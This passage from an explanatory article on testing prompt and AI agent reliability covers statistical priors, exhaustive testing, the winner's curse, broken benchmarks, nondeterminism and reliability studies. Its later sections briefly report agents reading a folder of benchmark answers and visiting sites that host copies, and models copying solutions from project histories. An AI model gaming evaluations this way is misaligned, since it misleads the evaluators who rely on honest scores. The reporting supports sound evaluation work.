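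To estimate the two priors, the researchers chose 70 tasks that either code or a prompt could handle, such as recognizing valid phone numbers. Language models wrote ten programs and ten prompts for each task. The programs count as code even though language models wrote them, because the category depends on what runs at the end. The researchers ran all 1,400 programs and prompts on about 100 cases each. Most of the programs were either always right or always wrong. The prompts had a much wider range of success rates, and many were nearly perfect.

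An example with invented priors shows the effect. Suppose success rates can take only four values, with the following probabilities before and after three passed tests:

| True success rate | Code, before | Code, after | Prompt, before | Prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 93% | 15% | 29% |
| 90% | 5% | 6% | 45% | 64% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

For the prompt, multiplying each prior probability by the chance of three successes gives 0.15 for a perfect prompt, 0.45 × 0.9³ = 0.328 for a 90 percent prompt, and 0.30 × 0.5³ = 0.038 for a 50 percent prompt. These add up to 0.516, so the probability that the prompt is perfect after three successes is 0.15 / 0.516, or 29 percent. The tests quickly expose useless code, and little of the code in this example is almost right. Almost-right prompts are common, and most of them pass three tests.

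In the example, 50 successes without a failure would raise the probability that a prompt is perfect to 98 percent. But if the nearly perfect prompts succeeded 99 percent of the time instead of 90, the same 50 successes would raise it to only 36 percent. The answer depends heavily on how many prompts fail very rarely, which is hard to measure because such prompts can succeed many times in a row. Zheng and colleagues ran each prompt on about 100 cases, so a prompt they recorded as perfect could still have a failure rate of 3 percent.

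Someone without a collection of earlier results might start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is then

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

A hundred clean runs therefore give only about a 50 percent chance that the next hundred will be clean. This prior also assigns zero probability to a success rate of exactly 100 percent, because it spreads the probability over infinitely many values. No number of clean runs can change that, so a person can conclude that a prompt is perfect only if their prior gives that possibility some weight.

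Zheng and colleagues propose building the prior from similar tasks and from prompts that behave similarly on them. They tested this on 60 combinations of model, prompt and method, and checked the predictions for each combination against 200 further cases. Their method predicted success rates better than the equal-likelihood prior or one built from the whole collection. It can err when tasks are worded alike but prompts have quite different success rates on them, as with chemistry and engineering questions.

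The gap between code and prompts also depends on the model. GPT-5-mini's success rates looked more like those for code than GPT-4o-mini's did. If this trend continues, a few passed tests will be better evidence that a prompt is reliable on a stronger model, though finding rare failures will still require a long test.

### Testing every case

When a task has a limited number of possible inputs, a developer can try them all. The seven-symbol A::B puzzle has four choices in each of seven places, or 4⁷ = 16,384 rows. If a deterministic model solves every row, its success rate is 100 percent, with no need for a confidence interval. The result covers only that model, that exact prompt and those rows.

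If the answers vary between runs, one pass over all the rows proves less. A pass with no failures would support an average failure rate below about 0.02 percent, but a single row could still fail 95 percent of the time and have succeeded by luck on its only run. To show that every row has a low failure rate, the developer would have to run each one many times.

The number of cases also grows quickly. Choltha's prize-winning entry cost about 23 cents per twelve-symbol row, so running all 16.8 million such rows once would cost nearly $3.9 million.

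Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, turns exhaustive testing into a measure called the zero-error horizon. The tester chooses a definition of size, such as the larger of two numbers to multiply, and checks every problem from the smallest size upward. If *Tₙ* contains all problems up to size *n*, and *C* contains all those the model answers correctly with a fixed prompt and no random choice of tokens, the horizon is

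$$\text{ZEH}=\max\{n : T_n\subseteq C\}.$$

Sato reported these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026:

| Task | Horizon | A failure at the next size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82, answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
| Whether a string has an odd number of 1s | 4 characters | 11000, answered odd |
| Whether parentheses are balanced | 10 characters | an 11-character string, answered balanced |
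| Fewest colors for a network | 4 points | a 5-point network, answered 3 instead of 2 |

The multiplication result is based on 15,876 correct products, since each number can range from 1 to 126. A random test on those products would also have found no errors, however long it was, but it would not have tested 127 × 82. An exact horizon can still cover very little. The horizon for strings of 0s and 1s covers only 30 strings.

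The multiplication prompt required GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer, so the result doesn't show how well it would do if it could write out the steps. Sato also tried the parentheses problem in the ordinary chat service with reasoning on, and the model still often got it wrong. Newer models, or the same model with a calculator, could have very different horizons.

A horizon shows early failures that an average can hide. Sato tested several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on all products up to 99 × 99. The versions with 32 billion and 72 billion internal settings both scored 98.6 percent, but their horizons were 33 and 42. A random sample of 50 products would include none of the larger model's errors about half the time.

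The horizon is also unstable because one new error on a small problem can lower it from 100 to 9. Sato accepts this instability in exchange for a measure that is sensitive to errors. The prompt's wording also affects the horizon. For a small Qwen2.5 model, it ranged from 9 to 15 across five ways of asking for the same product, and for a larger one, from 26 to 43. For critical uses, Sato recommends trying several prompts and taking the lowest horizon.

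Checking problems in batches can be up to about ten times faster for open models, but batching adds numbers in a different order, which can occasionally change an answer. Sato therefore warns that the model's arithmetic must be the same in the test as in actual use, which users of a commercial service can't arrange. Even a large speedup would not make it practical to check every problem in bigger tasks. Checking all 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers would take about 26 years at a thousand products per second.

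## What can make a refined prompt look better than it is?

Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts, tests each one on 20 cases, and finds one that gets all 20 right. If every prompt has a true success rate of 90 percent and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 93 percent. The developer would probably keep that prompt and expect it to work every time, but it would fail on about one new case in ten.

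A single prompt of that quality has a 12 percent chance of a perfect score. With five prompts, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score rises to 48 percent, and with ten it is 73 percent. A score of 20 out of 20 therefore means little to someone who doesn't know how many prompts the developer tried.

These figures are somewhat too high for real tests, because prompts tested on the same cases tend to fail on the same hard ones. If every prompt fails on one case, none can get a perfect score. The highest score is still usually due partly to luck.

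### The winner's curse

The option that looks best in a noisy comparison usually looks better than it is, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Testing each prompt on more cases reduces the problem. In the example, the highest score among the 20 prompts averages 99.6 percent when each prompt is tested on 20 cases, and about 95 percent when each is tested on 100.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when someone picks the best of *K* candidates on a fresh set of cases:

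$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates. The last factor is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of *K* random draws exceeds the mean, about 1.87 for 20 draws. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and half their variance is chance, the highest-scoring of 20 prompts looks about 3.7 points better than it is.

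People who test one edit at a time face the same problem. Suppose an edit lowers the success rate by 3 points, and the measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The edit will appear to help about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, the apparent gain will average about 1.6 points. Anyone who keeps every edit that seems to help will probably keep some harmful ones.

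In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on mathematics and law questions, using eleven open models and two ways of searching for prompts. On average, the best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, which was a weighted average of the scores of all the shortlisted prompts. A prompt that scored 10 points higher got only about 11 percent more weight, so the reference was close to a plain average. The gap therefore overstates the role of luck, because the best prompt may really be better than the average one.

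They also chose the winning prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. The winner scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both choosing and scoring. That difference is a better estimate of how much luck raised the score, though choosing on half as many questions also produces slightly worse winners.

Even a small overstatement of a prompt's score can change which prompt is chosen. In one search for a better mathematics prompt with the open model GLM-4, the best new prompt scored 25.7 percent and the default prompt 25.5 percent. When one set of questions was used to choose prompts and another to score them, the new prompts averaged 24.8 percent, slightly below the default.

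### Why a held-out test works only once

Good luck on the practice cases doesn't carry over to new ones, so a score on held-out cases is free of this bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that separate data is needed for a different reason than usual in machine learning. The model doesn't learn from the cases when a prompt is tested on them, but the person who picks the highest-scoring prompt has used those cases to choose it.

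In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) refined prompts for linking software requirements to the documents that implement them, and tested the prompts on separate data. They took worked examples from 40 percent of the data, designed and ranked prompts on 20 percent, and kept the last 40 percent for the final evaluation. They criticize an earlier study for reporting results on the same data used to design its prompts.

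The bias returns when developers use the held-out test repeatedly. Suppose a prompt scores 97 out of 100, and the developer reads the three failures, adds a rule for each, and runs the test again. The new score may be 100 even if the rules do nothing for other cases, because the test has become part of the practice material. Trying ten versions on the same test and keeping the best one also biases the score, even if the developer never reads the failures.

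*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that an algorithm can check a large number of hypotheses against one held-out set without overfitting to it, even when each hypothesis depends on earlier results. One of its tools is differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single case has much influence on the result. Most people who refine prompts will find it simpler to keep a second set of cases and use it once, after the last edit.

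### Tests that reject correct work

A fresh test can still mislead if its answer key contains errors. If 5 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a prompt that always produces the right answer scores 95. A prompt that scores 100 has reproduced all five errors, yet an optimizer would choose it over the correct one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes flaws of this kind in a well-known set of 500 software problems. The model receives a bug report and the program's code, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138. The tests required details of one particular solution in 35.5 percent, and checked features that the problem description didn't mention in another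 18.8 percent.

One problem is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem's report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the full set, so a model that fixed every bug as described but never guessed a hidden requirement would score at most about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, and nobody could tell from that number how many of the remaining failures were due to the model.

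A score above such a ceiling is suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter had been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, so the model had apparently learned about the real change from its training data. The presence of a test's questions or solutions in training data is called contamination.

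To see how common contamination was, OpenAI had GPT-5 try different prompts on three other models over 15 turns, looking for details the models could know only from training. All three reproduced original fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. A prompt optimizer could happen to find similar prompts. A prompt that helps the model remember a published fix raises the score, but that gain would disappear on new bugs.

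OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, counted 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. Some of the tasks' tests were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes.

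A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 73 percent by the lower count of broken tasks and 66 percent by the higher count. But the best model had already scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed some broken tasks, perhaps through an incomplete fix, a lucky guess about a hidden requirement, or a remembered solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, which is why Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test.

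The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate also includes tests that are too lenient, which may explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

People who refine prompts naturally study the failures, which can reveal a test that rejects correct work. To find a test that accepts wrong work, they also have to check some of the successes.

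### Requirements that the score leaves out

A score can be accurate and still cover only part of what the prompt is supposed to achieve. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested three optimizers for this problem: GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2 (part of the DSPy toolkit). They preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses and measures before the main runs, though in their own code repository instead of an outside registry.

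The starting prompt for HotpotQA told Claude Haiku 4.5 to do four things besides answering correctly:

- Reply with a JSON object and nothing else.
- Cite only paragraphs that appear in the supplied text.
- Write "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain the answer.
- Keep the answer to 20 words or fewer.

The optimizers could rewrite the whole prompt, but their score depended only on whether the answer matched the correct one. Han and Kim then used a program to check the other requirements on 450 test questions, a third of which had no answer in the text. They ran each optimizer three times and limited replies to 200 tokens. They later retested the finished prompts with a 1,024-token limit.

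| Percent of HotpotQA replies | Limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, where an answer exists | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No readable JSON answer | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "UNANSWERABLE", where no answer exists | 200 | 89.3 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 58.0 |
| | 1,024 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 87.8 |

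With the 200-token limit, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but the share of replies that broke the citation rule also rose, by 11 to 42 points. The optimizers kept the requirements, but their new prompts led Haiku to reason in writing before it produced the JSON, so many replies reached the limit before the answer appeared. Han and Kim counted a reply without a readable answer as breaking every content requirement. All 1,629 such replies in the study were exactly 200 tokens long.

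With the longer limit, every reply contained a readable answer, and none of the three content requirements was more than about half a point worse than with the starting prompt. Accuracy rose further, and MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimizer to the strongest. The damage had come almost entirely from longer replies running into the short limit.

Between 26 and 62 percent of the replies still put reasoning before the JSON object, so a program that accepts only JSON would reject them. Most replies to the starting prompt also included more than the JSON object, but the extra text was usually code formatting around it, which is easy to strip.

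Han and Kim considered the reply limit as an explanation only after seeing their results. They then tested it directly by rerunning the experiment with the longer limit, so it deserves more trust than most explanations found afterward. The result is still narrow because they used one task model and saw large losses only on HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, the optimized prompts made Haiku better at recognizing unanswerable questions.

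Adding the requirements to the score only partly solved the problem. When any violation counted as a failed answer, GEPA and TextGrad produced much cleaner JSON but lost 6 and 14 points of accuracy. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt every time. Han and Kim recommend reporting the share of unreadable and cut-off replies alongside accuracy.

### Running each case once at temperature 0

A developer who sets the temperature to 0 may run each case only once, expecting a second run to give the same reply. The replies can still differ because server load can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

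The order of additions matters because computers round the results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model performs a very large number of additions for each token.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate test, a server took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with these routines and 26 seconds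 without them.

Two different replies to the same prompt can both be correct, but in a calculation, one changed digit could turn a success into a failure. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs to repeated prompts about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time. These figures measure changes in the text, not how often an answer became wrong.

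Some services let users fix the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness in choosing tokens and does not remove the arithmetic differences. Repeated runs are therefore still necessary at temperature 0, preferably at different times of day so that the server load varies.

### A new model behind the same prompt

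A tested prompt can also perform worse after a provider changes the model or its servers without telling users. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates changed little or improved the results, but performance fell in 22.9 percent of cases.

Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. After one minor update, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to write easy-to-skim replies and 14 percent less likely to mention customer support. A developer may never have asked for either, because the old version did both by default. A prompt can therefore look complete when it depends on default behavior that the next version lacks. These models are now old, and newer ones may change less or more between versions.

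In a small manual check reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure, and only repeated runs on both days would have distinguished the two explanations.

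*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and to repeat all their tests after any update. A small set of cases run every day can catch large changes, but smaller losses take more cases to detect. If an update makes 10 percent of replies fail, a run of 29 cases that used to succeed every time has a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure.

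### Help that nobody recorded

People can improve a model's results in ways the score doesn't show. A hint about which approach to try can supply part of the solution, just as a user's corrections can leak an answer. OpenAI's attempt at First Proof, a research mathematics challenge from February 2026, shows how hard such results are to interpret without complete records.

The challenge consisted of ten problems whose solutions the organizers had not published. According to Scientific American, the rules prohibited mathematical input or prodding from people. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that at least five of its model's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. It also described what its staff had done:

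- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them.
- They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

OpenAI described this as limited human supervision and acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. The model was also still in training during the challenge. It solved two problems at first and more as training continued, so the five proofs came from several versions.

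A correct proof is still correct, but no one can calculate a success rate because the account doesn't include how many attempts each problem took, which version made them, or what the staff suggested. Expert selection wasn't fully reliable either. OpenAI first thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but later concluded it was wrong.

OpenAI later added an appendix with prompts and examples that "aim to simulate" its staff's exchanges with the models. These can show what kind of help the staff gave, but they can't replace the original transcripts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers had not kept clear records of the real exchanges. It adds that OpenAI has since developed a method that needs no human intervention, but has tested it on only one of the proofs.

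Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI solved eight problems, at least partly, compared with three by the public. It lists possible reasons for the difference, including undisclosed help from mathematicians, better unreleased models, and better ways of combining models. Google said its attempt involved no human intervention.

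The organizers changed the procedure for the second round. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the researchers ran every query themselves and had human referees judge the proofs, so nobody has to rely on a company's account of what its staff typed.

### What a credible report states

A reader can judge a claim about a refined prompt only if the report states how many prompts the developer tried, how many runs they made, which cases they held out, which model version they used, and what people did along the way. For an invented example, such a report could read:

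> The developer tried 34 prompts on 60 practice cases and chose one. That prompt then ran three times on each of 200 cases that nobody had used before. All three runs succeeded on 196 of the cases, or 98 percent (95 percent interval: 95 to 99). The model version was fixed and is named here with the test dates. It ran at temperature 0 with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Two replies reached that limit, and both counted as failures. A person wrote the prompts and checked the answer key before the test. During the test, nobody gave hints, repeated failed runs or selected replies.

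*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends recording the seed and, where the provider supplies one, the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration. It advises keeping the raw outputs as well. If someone later finds a mistake in the answer key, they can rescore those outputs, even if the provider has withdrawn the model.

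## How large is the gap between capability and reliability in current systems?

An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78 percent of a set of computer tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 percent all ten times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures for Agent S3, a program that lets a model view and operate a desktop by clicking and typing. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in desktop software and on websites. On about 42 percent of the tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others, although the model and the task stayed the same.

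This gap would be narrower over two runs and wider over a hundred, and it describes only one model on one benchmark.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The Princeton researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. They used the 165 validation tasks from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k, and left out 24 others in which another group had found errors.

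Each agent attempted every task five times with the same wording. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded requests, with tools that failed 20 percent of the time, and with changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules. This produced twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare |
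|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
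| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to everyday talk of an agent that works one day and fails the next. If *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, the task's score is

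$$C = (2\hat p-1)^2,$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

Suppose an airline customer is entitled to a refund. An agent that approves it in three of five runs scores 0.04, while one that wrongly refuses it all five times scores 1 because its behavior never changes. A high score can therefore mean that an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails, whereas pass^k counts only success.

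The preprint of the study calculated this measure incorrectly. It divided the observed variation by the largest variation possible at that success rate, but with five runs, its estimate of the observed variation was 5/4 of the correct value. Every mix of successes and failures therefore scored below zero, and the formula raised it to zero, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Four readers reported the mistake, and the final version corrects it. The range of 30 to 75 percent for outcome consistency in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *New Paper* comes from the old formula. Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, now shows corrected scores for agents between 0.55 and 0.87.

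Prompt robustness is an agent's success rate on reworded requests divided by its success rate on the original wording, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80 percent of tasks with the original wording and 72 percent with reworded requests scores 72/80, or 0.90.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The preprint had reached the same conclusion with 14 models released over 18 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models before them but no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker has no results for later models, and Princeton says it has yet to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8.

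On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, and the agents with those two scores have overall reliability scores of 0.69 and 0.85. The difference in reliability looks tiny by comparison, partly because a weak agent can't score very low on reliability. It fails many tasks every time, which counts as consistent, and it may keep most of its small accuracy when conditions change, which counts as robust. It is fairer to compare how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The stronger agent's shortfall is 76 percent smaller in accuracy and about 50 percent smaller in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

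The individual measures also improved at different rates. Recent models' confidence ratings match their average success rates better, and the models break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench. The models improved much less at recognizing which particular tasks they had failed. On that measure, a score of 0.5 means confidence does not help predict success, and the agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75. If agents could recognize their failures, a company could send those cases to a person and let the agent handle the rest.

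Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The temperature setting may also explain some of the slow progress. The researchers used temperature 0 where they could, but users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. Reasoning models are more common among the recent releases, and if their defaults include more randomness, the test made newer models look less consistent by comparison.

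In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues list reasons their conclusion could be wrong. One is that a straight line through the results, extended forward, would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt progress will be linear because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. Another is that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. For agents that act alone in high-stakes work, they think that would take 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy, which they don't believe current agents are on course to reach.

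### The same request in other words

The paper measures prompt robustness using five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o. In its example of poor robustness, a travel-booking agent books the right flight when a user asks for one "departing Friday morning", but searches for the wrong date when a colleague asks for one "leaving on Friday AM".

Only two of the 15 agents on the tracker kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy when requests were reworded, while 12 did when tools failed. Most agents can retry a failed search, but an agent that misreads a request gets no error message, so it has no obvious reason to try again.

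When prompts were reworded, most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the agent has. An airline agent can do only a few things, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same action. With a research question, a different reading can lead to a different web search, and every later step builds on what that search found.

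The ratio probably understates how much individual tasks change. It compares two averages, so a task that starts to fail can cancel out one that starts to succeed, much as the effects of "Please" and "I order you" cancelled out in the Wharton study. Chance, however, makes the change look larger. The score is capped at 1, so an unlucky result with the new wording lowers it, but a lucky one can't raise it above 1. Even an agent unaffected by wording would therefore average slightly below 1.

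These results matter for prompt refinement because a developer controls the system prompt but not how customers word their requests. A developer who tests each request in only one phrasing learns little about how the model handles other phrasings.

### Is reliability separate from accuracy in practice?

Rabanser and colleagues describe the twelve measures as independent of accuracy. The tracker's scores allow a check, because it publishes a full row of results for each agent. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Across the 15 agents, the correlations with accuracy are:

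| Score | Lowest | Highest | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Outcome consistency alone | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Prompt robustness alone | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

The overall score is far from independent of accuracy, and predictability is the main reason. The study summarizes predictability with the Brier score, which compares the agent's confidence *c* with the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

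$$P = 1-\text{average of }(c-y)^2.$$

An agent that reports 90 percent confidence after every task scores 0.99 on each success and 0.19 on each failure. Its average is 0.43 if it succeeds on 30 percent of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80 percent. That increase in predictability covers nearly the whole range in the table, but users still can't tell from the agent's confidence which answers to trust.

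Outcome consistency depends on accuracy in a less regular way. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for consistency because it fails most tasks every time. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3 percent accuracy. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it in three of five runs, its consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although most users would call the change an improvement. Consistency may have improved slowly partly because models are beginning to solve tasks they used to fail every time.

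Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100 percent accuracy would also be reliable, but they argue that current agents are far from that level and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. In the tracker, for example, one agent succeeds on 50.3 percent of tasks and another on 49.9 percent. The first keeps 96 percent of its accuracy after rewording, compared with 87 percent for the second, but its outcome consistency is lower, at 0.55 compared with 0.67. These differences could help a developer choose between the two agents, but they are much harder to see in the overall reliability scores, 0.80 and 0.77.

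A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers publicly comment on papers, had asked for an analysis of how the preprint's measures correlate, because averaging related measures counts the same property more than once. The reviewer also objected that equal weights don't suit every setting, since a financial company, for instance, would care more about harmful mistakes than about varying costs. The reviewer still recommended accepting the paper and called the lag in reliability its most important finding.

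The high correlation is consistent with that finding, since reliability can rise with accuracy but more slowly. However, it weakens the claim that reliability is a separate kind of progress, at least for the overall score. The claim has more support for prompt robustness, which is almost uncorrelated with accuracy across these agents. But fifteen agents from three companies are too few to estimate correlations precisely, and related models from one company are not independent evidence.

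### What two benchmarks can support

The τ-bench results cover only 26 airline tasks, so each task accounts for nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy, and repeated runs don't make up for having so few. GAIA is larger, but the two benchmarks show different amounts of improvement in reliability, so they can't establish one rate of progress for agents in general. The study also connected the model to its tools through only one program per benchmark. A program that retried failed steps or asked a person for approval could produce different results with the same model.

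The final version also fixes several faults in the GAIA setup. The agents could open a folder containing a file with the correct answers, and many of them went directly to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Missing software had also made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. A model that failed such a task all five times would have received a perfect consistency score.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody can list the requests an agent will receive or agree on everything that counts as a failure. The gap between capability and reliability therefore has no single size. A company can still measure it for its own agent by sampling the requests its customers make and running each one several times.

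Higher accuracy doesn't always bring more reliability, as the newest models' results on GAIA show. As the PREreview critic also noted, two benchmarks aren't enough to predict how far reliability will lag on medical, legal or financial work.

### How long a task can be at 50 and 80 percent

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the gap in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reached at least 16 hours at 50 percent and about 3 hours at 80 percent.

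METR obtains these figures by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *t* the length of a task, the curve has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a *b* of about 0.58. Extending the same curve to higher success rates gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90 percent and about 7 seconds at 99 percent. METR did not measure those last two values, and a few faulty test tasks could make them badly wrong. They do show how much shorter the tasks might have to be for a user who can tolerate few failures.

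The 80 percent rate is an average over tasks, so a model with a three-hour horizon may still fail some three-hour tasks every time. The horizon is based on how long a person would need, so a user can't infer from it how long the model will take.

For Mythos Preview, the 50 percent figure is only a lower bound. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 50 percent horizon was about 11 times the 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 and at least 5 times for Mythos Preview. We can't tell whether the ratio has shrunk, because it has no upper limit for Mythos Preview and the two results come from different sets of tasks. The 80 percent horizon grew from under half an hour for Opus 4.5 to about 3 hours for Mythos Preview, so reliability on longer tasks seems to have improved considerably, though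 it remains well behind what the model can do half the time.

### Refining a plan after every round

Princeton and METR compared models, but neither tested whether refining the instructions makes a model's results more repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this on OSWorld with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, an open model. They ran each task three times in each setting and recorded both the average success rate and the share of tasks the model completed all three times.

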